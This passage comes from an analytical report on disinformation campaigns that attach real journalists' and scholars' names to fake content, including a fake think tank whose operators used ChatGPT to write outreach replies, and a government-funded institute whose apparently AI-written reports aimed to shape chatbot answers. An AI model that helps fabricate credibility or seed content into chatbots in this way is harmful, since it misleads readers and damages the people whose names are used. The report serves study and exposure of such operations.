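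One of the journalists was Audrey Parmentier, who reports for the French outlet StreetPress and contributes to Le Monde. On 1 July 2025 a story under her name claimed that a surgeon had killed himself after promising to reveal that Brigitte Macron, the French president's wife, was transgender. Neither the surgeon nor the operation existed. "I've learned that I've been writing for this fake news outlet since March," Parmentier said in a statement quoted in Daly's *Fake News Flooding Europe?* She confirmed that she had nothing to do with the story and sought legal action.

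This kind of false authorship was much more damaging than IBI's. Kate Howell's name was on a competent policy brief that other people wrote. Parmentier's was on a lie about a real woman, so a reader who believed the byline would have thought Parmentier dishonest or foolish.

As with IBI, some of the names fitted the subject far better than others. Romain Fiaschetti, who mainly covers entertainment and sport for the French magazine *Public*, appeared as the author of a story about a nuclear company shipping radioactive waste to Armenia. A gynaecologist in Paris sent him the link on Facebook and asked whether he had published it, a message he at first took for spam. The Record's *Russia-linked group spoofing European journalists to spread disinformation* reports that *Public* then found the same site had impersonated several of its journalists, and that its editor-in-chief said the magazine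 would probably go to court. Radu Dumitrescu of Romania Insider was a more plausible choice for a false story about the Moldovan president, because he had often written about Russian operations.

The Gnida Project described these cases as the first in which Storm-1516 impersonated real, living journalists. Whether they were the first depends on what counts as impersonation. *‘I found out I’d been impersonated months later’* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, shows that in 2023 a fake newspaper called DC Weekly used a photograph of the Canadian writer Judy Batalion under the name "Jessica Devlin", with an invented biography.

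The case of Robert Schmidt, a German journalist living in France, is harder to classify. A video credited to a journalist of that name accused Olena Zelenska's charitable foundation of supplying children to paedophiles. Schmidt believes the operators found him on the internet. But his name is common in Germany, and neither person in the video is visible, so they may have invented a reporter who happened to share it. Either way, the story affected his work. He learned of it in March 2025, when an editor in eastern Europe emailed to ask for more details of his supposed investigation. Later, a source for an article about Belarus hesitated to work with him because of it. Schmidt told Maldita.es that he can't know how many others stayed away without telling him.

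Several of these people found out from a colleague, another editor or a stranger on Facebook who had seen the story. A sensational accusation prompts people to contact its supposed author, but a reposted academic article, like those on IBI's website, gives them no reason to.

Denials also do less harm to Storm-1516 than to IBI. IBI wanted people to keep citing its index, so a professor's denial could hurt it for as long as the institute existed. Storm-1516's operators only need a story to circulate for a few days, and can then abandon the website. Daly cites a count of 55.8 million views for five of the campaign's hoaxes in France between December 2024 and March 2025. Those hoaxes came before the known French cases of stolen bylines, so the count doesn't measure what the names added, but it suggests how widely a hoax can spread before its supposed author can deny writing it.

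The operators have continued to use real names. In March 2026, colleagues warned Jorge Liboreiro, who covers EU politics for Euronews, about a story under his name. It claimed that the Hungarian opposition leader Péter Magyar had attacked Donald Trump. Liboreiro said that even the style resembled his own.

### RRN's commentators

Recent Reliable News (RRN) was the main site that Doppelgänger ran under an original name rather than one copied from a real newspaper. Its operators had video of recognisable people giving their own opinions, which Storm-1516 had to fake. The interviewees included Lawrence Wilkerson, a retired US Army colonel and former chief of staff to Colin Powell, and Lembit Öpik, a former British member of parliament.

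Their names became news in November 2026, when the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, and Delfi Estonia reported on an archive of more than 500 interviews. Cristo's *Revealed* (2026) reports more than 500 interviewees from over 50 countries. DisinfoWatch's *14 Canadians Interviewed for Russia’s Doppelgänger Propaganda Network* (2026) instead describes more than 500 interviews with "hundreds of individuals", which is safer because some people gave several interviews. Nicolau's *Anchetă internațională în culisele propagandei Kremlinului* (2026), a Romanian summary of the investigation, reports that a former British MP gave at least three, which became more than a dozen articles.

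The interviews produced about 1,800 articles, or more than three per interview. An operator could ask a retired officer about NATO, sanctions and Ukraine in one video call and publish his answers separately on German, French and Polish sites.

The interviewees varied greatly in how much they knew. Some dealt with intermediaries, such as Raphael Machado, the leader of a Brazilian neo-fascist group, who arranged interviews with people in the United States, Canada and Britain. The Hungarian historian Tamás Krausz said that he had regularly spoken to Russian television and that nobody had told him his comments would appear on RRN or its German sites. EUalive's *When genuine interviews feed a Russian disinformation network* notes that the published clips were short extracts with the journalists' Russian questions removed. A German viewer would therefore have thought Krausz was talking to a German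 outlet.

Martin Laine, who led the investigation, contacted about 70 of the interviewees and offered them a chance to distance themselves. Very few did. One politician promised to be more careful but appeared in another video for the same campaign a few months later. Baltic Takes' *Leak reveals more than 500 Westerners* (2026), an openly scornful article, calls the general failure to respond "damning". Their silence is certainly less innocent than Francis Fukuyama's silence about IBI, because these people are on video and the only question is what they understood at the time. But some may have forgotten a half-hour call from three years earlier, and others may simply not answer reporters. *Russia Interviewed 500 Westerners to Fool You* (Coleman, 2026) reports that Matthew Gordon-Banks, a former Conservative MP who appeared in at least 16 of the articles, denies knowingly taking part.

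It isn't clear whether RRN paid any of the interviewees. Cristo quotes Öpik as saying "I go where the money is", but Öpik said this to another reporter at a party conference in 2025, and it is not evidence that RRN paid him. Laine's explanation, which doesn't require payment, is that most of the interviewees already held views that suited the Kremlin, and some of the conspiracy theorists among them rarely got interview requests from anyone else.

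None of the interviewees is known to have exposed RRN. Hackers broke into the site in 2024, and an anonymous person later turned it into a searchable archive of the interviews. The videos had already been online, with the speakers' names and faces. VSquare found some of Doppelgänger's interviews on accounts promoting IBI. Hundreds of people could have told reporters how RRN had approached them, but reporters first had to know who they were.

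### The Hanover Institute's missing authors

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy published 124 reports between 6 and 14 August 2026, less than two weeks before OpenAI exposed IBI. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) counted more than 560,000 words in them. Nearly every report's headline began with a question someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?"

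AI very probably wrote most of the institute's reports. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* tested three with detection software, which classified all three as entirely machine-written apart from the bibliographies. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* describes a test of 12 more with a different program, which flagged 11 as AI-written with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. These programs make mistakes, but they are unlikely to be wrong about all 15, and the institute released 73 reports in only two days.

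Unlike the three Russian operations, Hanover disclosed who was behind it. Piro, a New York media company, had registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 American law that requires people working for foreign governments to declare it. Every page carried a notice at the foot that Piro distributed the material for the Israeli government's advertising agency, through the advertising group Havas. According to The Jerusalem Post, the institute called itself government-funded and said it therefore did not describe itself as "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". Given these disclosures, it is debatable whether this was an influence operation in OpenAI's sense. Israel's foreign ministry says that it does not conduct influence operations in the United States.

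The disclosure had gaps, however. After the first press reports, Hanover added a page admitting that it had earlier claimed to operate "without external funding", and saying "that was true when it was written". The claim could have been true, but only for a short period. Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026), a study of the wording of popular videos, was originally dated 26 June. Piro's $900,000 contract for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot" dates from 30 April, and a further $100,000 order for "fact-based content" from 20 July. If the pilot paid only for other work, Hanover might have had no outside money in June. By 7 August the Justice Department had received the study as material distributed for Israel, so the old claim would have been false for anyone who saw it after that date.

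The two contracts total $1 million, but the filings do not show how much went to Hanover or whether Piro received the full amount. If the July order paid for all 124 reports and nothing else, each report cost about $800, more than three times Peace Data's top rate for a human writer.

Hanover named no researchers, real or invented. It explained on its website that findings should "stand or fall" on their sources, and that the subject attracts harassment. The second reason is fair, since people who write about Gaza do receive threats, but a report without an author also leaves nobody to answer questions about it. The website described an unnamed "original founder" whose grandmother had married an Auschwitz survivor, so readers could not check the story or contact him.

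The reports relied instead on the reputations of the organisations they cited, including the World Bank, UN agencies and Amnesty International. This was not false affiliation, because anyone may cite a published source and Hanover, unlike IBI, did not claim these bodies as partners. The Guardian found that 88 of the reports cited the same 2022 study of antisemitic Facebook comments, 454 times in total, including in reports on land registration and the death toll in Gaza. The study was correctly attributed, but the citations could still mislead readers because it had little to do with either subject.

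Famous names may also influence chatbots less than they influence people. Alice Lee of NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, told Responsible Statecraft that language models favour concrete statistics and strong citations, which the reports had plenty of. When The Jerusalem Post asked Perplexity whether Israel's army was the most moral in the world, the answer relied heavily on Hanover. Claude and Gemini did not cite it. A user who reads only the chatbot's answer may not see the notice at the foot of Hanover's page.

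Politico found the institute through Piro's filings and reported on it in mid-August. The Guardian wrote on 26 August that Hanover had published nothing since the first reports. Piro kept filing material for the same Israeli client until at least 4 September, according to the US Department of Justice, but the department's list of filings doesn't show which came from Hanover.

### What each method costs

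Copying articles saved IBI money and work. At Peace Data's top rate, commissioning 34 articles, the number copied in OpenAI's sample, would have cost $8,500, more than IBI's promoters spent on advertising with Meta. IBI would also have needed people to find the writers, answer their emails and edit their work. But IBI had to take the copied articles as they were, whereas Peace Data could commission articles on the subjects it wanted, and RRN could choose the questions and cut the answers.

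Hiring and interviewing people creates a risk of exposure, because they keep emails and remember who contacted them. But Peace Data's writers and RRN's guests did not expose either operation. Most of them didn't know there was anything to expose, and those who suspected it had reasons to keep quiet. Their evidence became useful only after platforms or hackers had begun to uncover the operations.

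The methods differ most when someone checks a name by contacting the person it belongs to. A suspicious editor who wrote to Walters in July 2020 would have learned that she did write for Peace Data, and might have trusted the site more. In Hanover's case, there was no author to contact. One phone call to Aaronson would have exposed her IBI listing, but IBI was partly protected because it also had willing participants, such as Rachel Avraham, who could have confirmed her own connection.

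| Campaign | Whose names it used | What they knew | Whether they were paid | What appeared under their names | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace Data, 2020 | More than 20 freelance journalists | That they wrote for the site, but not that it was Russian | Up to $250 per article | Their own articles, some with a changed angle | Facebook and Twitter removed its accounts |
| Storm-1516, cases from 2025 | Living journalists, including Parmentier and Fiaschetti | Nothing | No | Invented scandals | Researchers, colleagues and readers noticed |
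| RRN, from 2022 | Hundreds of commentators | Varied, and often unclear | Unclear | Their own words, often cut and reused | Hackers broke in, and reporters studied the resulting archive |
| Hanover Institute, 2026 | No authors, only the organisations and studies it cited | Not applicable | Not applicable | Unsigned reports, very probably AI-written | Politico read Piro's official filings |
| IBI, 2025–2026 | Hundreds of listed experts, some of them willing | Nothing, in the case of those who have denied a connection | No, for those who denied a connection | Mostly copied articles, some with the wrong author | OpenAI traced the ChatGPT accounts promoting it |

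## How a false list of experts creates credibility

Most people who came across IBI probably first saw a post or comment on social media, and would have reached its list of experts several clicks later, if at all. The list could help the operation only by making the rest of the site easier to believe.

### From a Substack reply to the index

A Substack writer who has just posted about migration might get a reply in good English from an account with IBI's name and logo, asking her to follow its channel. To her, it would look as if someone at a research institute had read her work. OpenAI found that the operators used ChatGPT to write replies like this.

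A reader who follows the channel may open an article it promotes, such as the brief on migration governance. The brief is competent because IBI copied it from the Migration Policy Institute, but the reader may conclude that IBI itself does serious research.

The author's page gives the reader a name, a photograph and an employer. These details seem to confirm that a particular scholar stands behind the article and would have to answer for its mistakes. A search for the name usually leads to a real academic, but does not show whether that academic has ever heard of the International Burke Institute.

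The expert list has hundreds of names, including Fukuyama's. A reader may reason that so many people with reputations to lose would not have joined a fraud, or that one of them would have noticed by now. False affiliation creates credibility mainly through this reasoning, because the scholars seem to vouch for pages they had nothing to do with.

A reader first encounters the operation's politics in the sovereignty index and the country reports. By then she has seen several things that looked sound. She can't check how IBI calculated the ranking, but it appears to be the work of the people on the list.

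All of these pages came from IBI's website, so they count as one source and do not confirm one another.

Fake and misleading institutes have used this method before. *The art of deception* (2025), an On Think Tanks article, describes organisations that call themselves think tanks to push a hidden agenda, often for a company or an industry. They put "institute" or "centre" in their names, publish well-designed reports and point to their members' academic affiliations. According to the article, research by On Think Tanks found that audiences judge think tanks by such outward signs and rarely, if ever, check the quality of their research.

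Ynetnews points out that users could share a "study" or an index from IBI instead of an openly pro-Kremlin post. Someone who already believes that Germany is an American colony might find Fukuyama's name useful in an argument, and the list would then affect people who never visit the site.

No one has reported a real reader who followed this path. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the link to a credible-looking institution led "anyone who came across" the posts to believe they represented verified research. That is a guess about what readers believed, and OpenAI had said only that the institution appeared credible.

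### Experiments on trusted sources

The Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published the classic experiment in 1951 as *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They had 61 students read four short articles, on antihistamines, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Some students read an article with the name of a source they trusted, and others read the same text with the name of one they distrusted. The article on submarines, for example, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. The students gave their opinions before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later.

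When the source was trusted, 23 percent of the students moved towards the article's position, after subtracting those who moved the other way. When it was distrusted, the net figure was 6.6 percent. The gap was widest on submarines, where the net change was 36 percent for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. But on the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune*. The students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source, so the names affected only what they accepted.

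The submarine result exaggerates what IBI could gain from its list, even though it seems to strongly support hiding a Russian message behind an American name. Hovland and Weiss compared trusted sources with distrusted ones. Without Fukuyama and the others, IBI would have been unknown, and would have started with much more credibility than *Pravda*.

The advantage was also gone after four weeks. The net change had fallen to about 12 percent for the trusted sources and risen to 14 percent for the distrusted ones, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled later experiments and found that it was stronger when people learned that a source was unreliable only after reading the message. Anyone who read IBI's reports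 in the spring of 2026 and heard about OpenAI's findings in August received the information in that order.

Later reviews mostly support Hovland and Weiss. In *Source Effects in Communication and Persuasion Research* (1993), Wilson and Sherrell found that a source's expertise mattered more than any other trait they examined and accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in persuasion. Their averages come from studies that reported significant effects, so they are probably too high. Pornpitakpan (2004) reviewed five decades of research in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* and concluded that credible sources are usually more persuasive, with exceptions. For instance, an audience that already agrees with a message may respond no better to a credible source, and sometimes responds worse. IBI's list may therefore have done little to persuade subscribers of an anti-Ukrainian Telegram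 channel.

How much a reader cares also matters. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) had students listen to a proposal for a compulsory final exam, attributed either to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a high-school class. Students were swayed mainly by the supposed author when the exam was due to start in ten years, and mainly by the quality of the arguments when it might apply to them. Very few people have a personal stake in where Switzerland ranks for sovereignty, so a visitor to IBI's site was more like the students who were told the exam was ten years away.

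An academic source can make even nonsense more believable. For *The Einstein Effect* (2022), Hoogeveen and colleagues showed meaningless but profound-sounding statements to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. People found the statements more credible when they were attributed to a scientist rather than a spiritual guru. The false list of experts might have made a term like "cognitive sovereignty" more credible in the same way.

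*Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2017) comes closest to testing the readers a think tank usually wants to reach. Doberstein gave Canadian civil servants summaries of policy research and randomly varied the stated source. They rated the same research as considerably more credible when it was attributed to academics than to a think tank or an advocacy group. If officials elsewhere respond the same way, the names of the professors IBI listed would have given its work more credibility than its own name did. But the participants rated single pieces of research, and Doberstein did not test whether a list of professors makes the institute that publishes it more credible.

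Other experiments have found that the source makes little or no difference. In *Emphasizing Publishers Does Not Effectively Reduce Susceptibility to Misinformation on Social Media*, Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) found that making a headline's publisher more visible did not help nearly 7,000 Americans tell true headlines from false ones. One likely reason is that people judge a headline mainly by whether it sounds plausible. Much of the writing in IBI's country reports was so heated that a famous name elsewhere on the site might not have made it more believable.

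Carter and Carter's *Questioning More* (2021) found that showing Americans material from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, raised support for the United States giving up its cooperative leadership role in the world by 10 to 20 percentage points. The effect persisted when they were told that the Russian government paid for RT. If that is typical, the operators did not need to invent an Israeli think tank to persuade readers. But people in an experiment read what the researchers give them. Outside it, many would not click on RT, and most editors would not cite it, so a disguise could still help a message reach people who would otherwise never see it.

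Given the experiments, the list probably made the institute slightly more credible to readers who knew and cared little about the subject. None of the experiments tested a list of experts who hadn't agreed to be on it.

### When a list is evidence

Economic signaling theory explains why a list of experts can deserve attention and why IBI's did not. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence argued that even if university teaches nothing useful, employers can use a degree to identify able applicants, as long as less able ones find it too hard to get. Employers could not use a degree this way if anyone could buy one for a few dollars.

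A visitor could reasonably treat a good list of experts as a sign that an institute is real, because a genuine institute has to persuade scholars to join. Scholars may ask who funds it, read its publications or call a colleague who knows the director, so recruiting them would be slow and risky for a fake institute. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* notes that credibility is often easier to fake than to earn. IBI copied scholars' names and photographs instead of recruiting them.

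To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader comes across 200 unfamiliar institutes, 100 genuine and 100 fake. Of the genuine ones, 80 list well-known experts.

| | Genuine institutes with a list | Fake institutes with a list | Chance that an institute with a list is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes find a list hard to produce | 80 | 20 | 80 of 100, or 80 percent |
| Fakes can copy a list | 80 | 80 | 80 of 160, or 50 percent |

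Before looking for a list of experts, the reader gives each institute a 50 percent chance of being genuine. Seeing a list raises that chance to 80 percent if fake institutes find lists hard to produce, but leaves it at 50 percent if they can copy one as easily as a genuine institute can recruit experts. Readers who are used to lists being hard to fake, and don't realise that they are now dealing with ones that are easy to copy, will be 80 percent confident that an institute is genuine when they should be 50 percent confident.

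The error grows if the reader treats every page as independent evidence. Suppose the article, the author's page, the expert list and the index each seem four times as likely to come from a genuine institute as from a fake one. If the four were independent, even odds would rise to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256 to 1, and the reader would be more than 99 percent sure. But anyone who can fake one of these pages can probably fake the others too, so the true odds may have hardly changed.

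Far fewer than half of the institutes people come across are fake. If 5 in 100 were, and fakes could copy lists of experts freely, an institute would have a 95 percent chance of being genuine with or without a list. A reader who trusts an unfamiliar institute is therefore usually right, which is a large part of why an operation like IBI can get away with a false list.

Copying was also more attractive because IBI evidently ran little risk of being caught. If it had listed 200 people without their consent for just six months, there would have been 1,200 person-months in which somebody could have noticed, yet no public complaint from before OpenAI's report has come to light.

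The list might have made the institute less credible to a reader who knew how think tanks recruit. An institute less than a year old, with no named founder, would find it very hard to sign up hundreds of scholars, let alone two as famous as Fukuyama and Chomsky. A list of a dozen obscure professors might have been more convincing. But the list was presumably meant for people who wouldn't think to ask how old the institute was, and they would have missed the problem.

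### How many people the operation reached

Few people seem to have seen IBI's posts. OpenAI reported that they typically got "low numbers of views" and that the official IBI accounts had few subscribers, but it gave no figures for either.

Meta reported that the network had about 200 followers on Facebook and about 200 on Instagram, the smallest following in any of its nine short case studies. The next smallest network, run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, had about 500 Instagram followers, and each of the other seven had more than 12,000. Follower counts don't show how many people saw the smallest network's advertisements.

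The operation did better on Telegram, where its channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Ynetnews, citing the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, reports about 20,000 for Lahme Ente. If all twelve channels for which an operator made logos were in that range, they had 120,000 to 240,000 followers in total. The number of actual people would be lower, because one person can follow several channels and operators can buy fake followers.

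These followers belonged to the channels, not to IBI, and only some of the channels ever mentioned the institute. Someone who subscribes to Lahme Ente for recent headlines such as "Europe's Inevitable Downfall" may not have heard of IBI, let alone looked at its experts. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives the Telegram figures right after the low numbers for the institute's own accounts, so a hurried reader could easily mistake them for the institute's audience.

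OpenAI used the Breakout Scale to summarize the operation's reach. *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 Brookings Institution paper by Ben Nimmo, sorts influence operations into six categories by how far they spread. Nimmo later joined OpenAI's investigations team.

| Category | What it requires | What is known about IBI |
|---|---|---|
| One | Spreads in one community on one platform | Went further |
| Two | Spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one | Posts on at least five platforms |
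| Three | Spreads in several communities on several platforms | OpenAI saw some signs of authentic audiences |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | Articles by outside contributors in established outlets |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | Nothing known |
| Six | Leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | Nothing known |

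OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three but didn't say what signs of authentic audiences it had found. The Telegram followers are the obvious candidate, but a high follower count has not been enough in the past. Helgoland Bite, another Russian operation, had more than 27,000 followers on X, but OpenAI rated it towards the upper end of Category Two because there was little authentic engagement. OpenAI must either have seen more evidence in IBI's case or have been a little more generous.

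The rating also depends on what counts as part of the operation. If the Telegram channels supplied the authentic audience, the institute on its own might belong in Category Two. But the index has also appeared in what Šlerka calls reputable media, which could justify Category Four, although the known examples came from outside contributors. Category Three is a reasonable compromise.

Claimed partnerships can affect a rating too. OpenAI originally put a different operation, Stop News, in Category Three largely because of its apparent "information partnerships". The operation's main X account for Africa had only 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. An investigator who took IBI's claimed partnerships at face value would have rated the institute too highly as well.

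Even a correct rating doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. An operation in Category One could persuade more people than one in Category Four. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents it as an advantage that analysts can use the scale without measuring changes in people's behaviour. That makes the scale practical for rating IBI, since nobody surveyed its readers before and after they saw the site.

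### Whether the infrastructure matters more than the audience

OpenAI argues that the operation matters less for its audience than for the infrastructure it built, a website with experts, articles and an index. The operators could have expanded it over time. Brandt agrees that the reach was modest and the infrastructure notable.

A think tank does not need many readers if the ones it has can spread its claims. An editor who accepts an opinion piece or an official who puts the index in a briefing could pass IBI's claims on to thousands of people who have never seen its Facebook page. If the aim was to be cited in Western media, as in the Social Design Agency's plan, its follower count would be a poor measure of success.

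*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) similarly argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral but not those that do not need wide exposure. It proposes also looking at how far an operation has worked its way into communities, at people's individual conversations with AI, and at the information inside AI models. For IBI, this would mean checking whether chatbots repeat its ranking.

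A list of experts that no one reads has no effect on public opinion, however much work went into it. IBI's promoters bought advertisements, wrote to strangers on Substack and posted on at least five platforms, but gained only a few hundred followers on Meta's services. IBI therefore looks more like an institute that tried to find an audience and mostly failed than one with great unused potential.

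Even wide exposure would not guarantee an effect. *Conditions of subversive reach* (Santos Okholm, 2025) notes that scholars have recently questioned whether Russian information warfare can persuade the general public at all. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady et al., 2023) found no meaningful relationship between Americans' exposure to the agency's posts during the 2016 election and changes in their attitudes or voting. One percent of the users studied accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and the most exposed users were already strongly Republican.

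The infrastructure was also less impressive than it looked. OpenAI writes that no other Russia-linked operation it had disrupted went to "such elaborate lengths", but much of the material was copied articles and names. Someone with a spreadsheet and a web designer could have put most of it together in a few weeks, though the index took more work. If the site was cheap to build, its existence is weak evidence of a large investment. But the operators would not have lost much from its exposure either, and they could build another under a different name.

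OpenAI and Brandt also had reasons to emphasise the infrastructure. OpenAI had just exposed an operation with very few readers, so it needed to show why the operation mattered anyway. Brandt uses the case to argue that AI companies should publish regular threat reports. Neither motive makes them wrong, and both were open about the small audience.

Another Russian campaign suggests that a fake institute can be put to use quickly. According to Meta's report, the campaign used a fictitious research institute to disguise opinion surveys aimed at Moldova. The surveys often contained leading questions. The operators then advertised the results as if they were trustworthy statistics, so they did not have to wait for a newspaper to cite them. About 8,000 accounts followed the Facebook Pages of the wider network, which also targeted the United States, Ukraine and several African countries.

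On balance, OpenAI is right that the site was the most interesting part of the operation, though the objection about its effect so far is also correct. By August 2026, IBI's website might have fooled an editor, but there was very little evidence that it had fooled many people. Its value lay in what it could have become. Exposure has made that less likely, although International Business Times published a respectful explanation of the index three weeks later.

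### What would show the effect of the names

Wanless (2020) points out in *On Disinformation* that the effects of an influence operation are hard to measure even when there is evidence of the operation itself. The effect of one part is even harder to isolate. No published source shows how much the false list added to what IBI would have achieved with the same articles and index but no well-known names.

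The website's server logs would show how many visitors opened the expert list and whether they downloaded the index more often than other visitors. But people who read an institute's list of experts are probably more interested in the institute to begin with, so a difference would not prove that the names caused it. The social media platforms could compare views and clicks for posts that mentioned a well-known scholar with those for posts that did not, but the posts would also differ in subject.

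Reporters could learn more by asking the editors who published articles about the index whether they had looked at IBI's site before accepting a piece, and whether the experts listed there had influenced their decision. There are only a handful of these editors, and some might be reluctant to admit that the list had impressed them or that they had not looked at the site.

An experiment would show most clearly how much a list of experts adds to an institute's credibility. Researchers could invent an institute, show half of the participants a website listing well-known scholars and the other half the same site without the names, and ask how much they trusted the institute's ranking. The scholars would have agreed to take part. If 30 percent trusted the ranking without the names and 35 percent with them, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance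 of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They would also have to tell participants afterwards that the institute was invented.

A third group could see the names and then read that one of the scholars had denied any connection to the institute. This would show whether a denial cancels the benefit of the list or leaves the institute less credible than if it had named nobody.

Such an experiment would still overstate what happened in 2026, because its participants would have to look at the list. Most people who saw a post about IBI probably scrolled past it.

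## What happened to the listings and what listed scholars can do

IBI kept publishing on its website after OpenAI's report. OpenAI could ban the ChatGPT accounts that promoted the site, but it had no control over the site itself.

### The website after August

In the first known change, IBI replaced Kate Howell's name on the migration brief with Kate Hooper's within two days of the report. Quiroz-Gutierrez, who noticed the change, doesn't say whether IBI had also removed Howell's name and photograph from the list of experts.

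IBI was slower to correct claims that made it look important. Brandt noted that the website still named UNICEF as a partner on 3 September. Radim Polčák's page was still in the "experts" section in early October, when Šlerka linked to it.

On 22 October, a few hours after The Insider published its investigation, the International Burke Institute's site became a parody. The name changed to the "Ilya Boxer Institute", and the index rated boxer shorts in the language of policy reports. The Insider also quotes washing instructions from the site that warn against bleach.

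Rotten Reliable News very likely carried out the hack. The group runs rrn.world, a web address that once belonged to the Doppelgänger campaign, and every page of the parody carried that address as a signature. The group claimed the hack on X the next day. According to CRC, the group said it got in through a basic flaw that let an ordinary user create an administrator account. CRC writes that The Insider attributed the takeover to the group, but The Insider's article reports only the signature and calls it a joke. Anyone could have signed the pages that way. Still, nobody else has claimed the hack, and the group knew how it was done.

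Nobody has publicly identified the group's members or funders. CRC thinks the group behaves more like a semi-independent organisation, perhaps with contacts among investigators or intelligence agencies, than a unit openly run by a state, but admits that this is speculation.

By 2 November, IBI had replaced the parody with its restored site and was publishing new posts, so the hack removed the false listings for eleven days at most. According to CRC's account, first published on 16 November, the institute's Telegram channel was also back to normal.

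It is not publicly known whether the expert pages came back. If IBI restored the whole site from a backup, the pages probably returned with it, but IBI could have removed the names most likely to cause trouble. The last false listing confirmed to be online was Polčák's page, in early October.

The hack may have made things harder for the scholars. CRC warns that such attacks can disrupt a target before investigators have collected evidence, and the hackers' online copy preserves the parody, not the original site. A scholar who finds a false listing should therefore save a dated copy of the page, with its address, before complaining to anyone. IBI changed Howell's article within days, and it is difficult to sue over an altered page without a record of the old one.

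### Which remedies fit which scholar

IBI credited Susan Aaronson correctly but called her its expert, credited Howell with other people's work, and put another professor's name on Yunas Samad's article. Because their complaints differ, most of the available remedies help only one or two of them.

| Remedy | Aaronson | Howell | Samad |
|---|---|---|---|
| False endorsement, US Lanham Act | Possible | Weak, since few Americans know her name | No |
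| US state publicity and privacy law | Possible | Difficult from Australia | No |
| False attribution, UK copyright law | No, she wrote the article | Possible | No, but he may have a right to be named |
| European data-protection law | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Copyright takedown | Depends on the article's licence | Only if she owns the photograph | Yes |
| Complaint to the host | Yes, with little legal force | Yes, with little legal force | Yes, backed by copyright |

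The non-profit registered in Israel is an obvious defendant in any of these lawsuits, but a foreign claimant would have to sue there or get an Israeli court to enforce a foreign judgment. Either would very probably cost more than any damages.

### False endorsement and the use of a name

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the main American trademark statute, comes closest to describing what IBI did to Aaronson. It allows a lawsuit against anyone who uses a name or a false statement in commerce, in connection with goods or services, in a way likely to deceive people about an "affiliation, connection, or association" with another person. The claimant does not need a registered trademark.

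Arguing that it sold nothing would not necessarily protect IBI, because American courts have applied the act to non-profit organisations, and IBI asked for donations. It would have a better chance with two other arguments. First, courts consider how well the relevant audience knows the person's name, which would help Francis Fukuyama more than a professor known mainly in her own field. Second, the Supreme Court ruled in *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) that the act covers only uses in commerce within the United States. Aaronson would therefore have to show that IBI was addressing Americans, perhaps through its advertisements or its reports on American politics.

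The act does not help Samad. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods under section 43(a) means the producer of the physical goods, not the person whose ideas they contain. An author who has lost credit for an article therefore has to rely on copyright law.

State laws protect names and photographs more directly, but they vary. Under section 3344 of California's Civil Code, someone who knowingly uses a person's name or photograph in advertising or selling without consent owes at least $750. New York's Civil Rights Law requires written consent for uses in advertising or trade. Both laws apply more clearly to product advertisements than to a free website, though a list of experts next to a request for donations might count as advertising.

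Aaronson works in Washington, DC, where the courts recognise a claim for appropriating someone's name or likeness. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, describes this as taking the benefit of a person's reputation or prestige, whether or not the benefit is financial, which is almost exactly what a false list of experts does. IBI could lawfully say that she wrote her article, so the claim would depend on the word "expert" and the rest of the page.

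She might also sue for false light, which means publicly giving a false impression of someone. The impression must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and the publisher must have known it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. A listing at an obscure institute would hardly have met that test in the spring of 2026. After OpenAI linked the institute to a Russian influence operation, the listing became much more damaging, and IBI could no longer plausibly claim it hadn't considered the matter.

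### False authorship in British law

Section 84 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives people a right not to be falsely named as the author of a literary work. When the work appears online, the claimant must show that the publisher knew, or had reason to believe, that the credit was false.

This right belongs to the person wrongly named. The unnamed Nottingham professor credited with Samad's article has the best claim because they work in Britain. Howell could also sue, but would need to show that IBI was publishing to readers in Britain. IBI would probably say that it had honestly confused two women called Kate. A letter from Howell would have ended that excuse from the day it arrived, but IBI changed the credit so soon after OpenAI's report that there may have been only a day or two of false credit left to sue over.

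Howell has less recourse in her own country, Australia. Under its Copyright Act 1968, the right against false attribution belongs to the real author. The three people who wrote the migration brief might have a claim under that right, but Howell, whose name and face were on the page, would not.

In Britain, section 77 of the 1988 act gives Samad his own right to be identified as the author, but only if he has first asserted it, usually in a line printed with the work. If he did, he could complain that IBI left his name off, whatever name it used instead.

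### Correction and erasure in Europe

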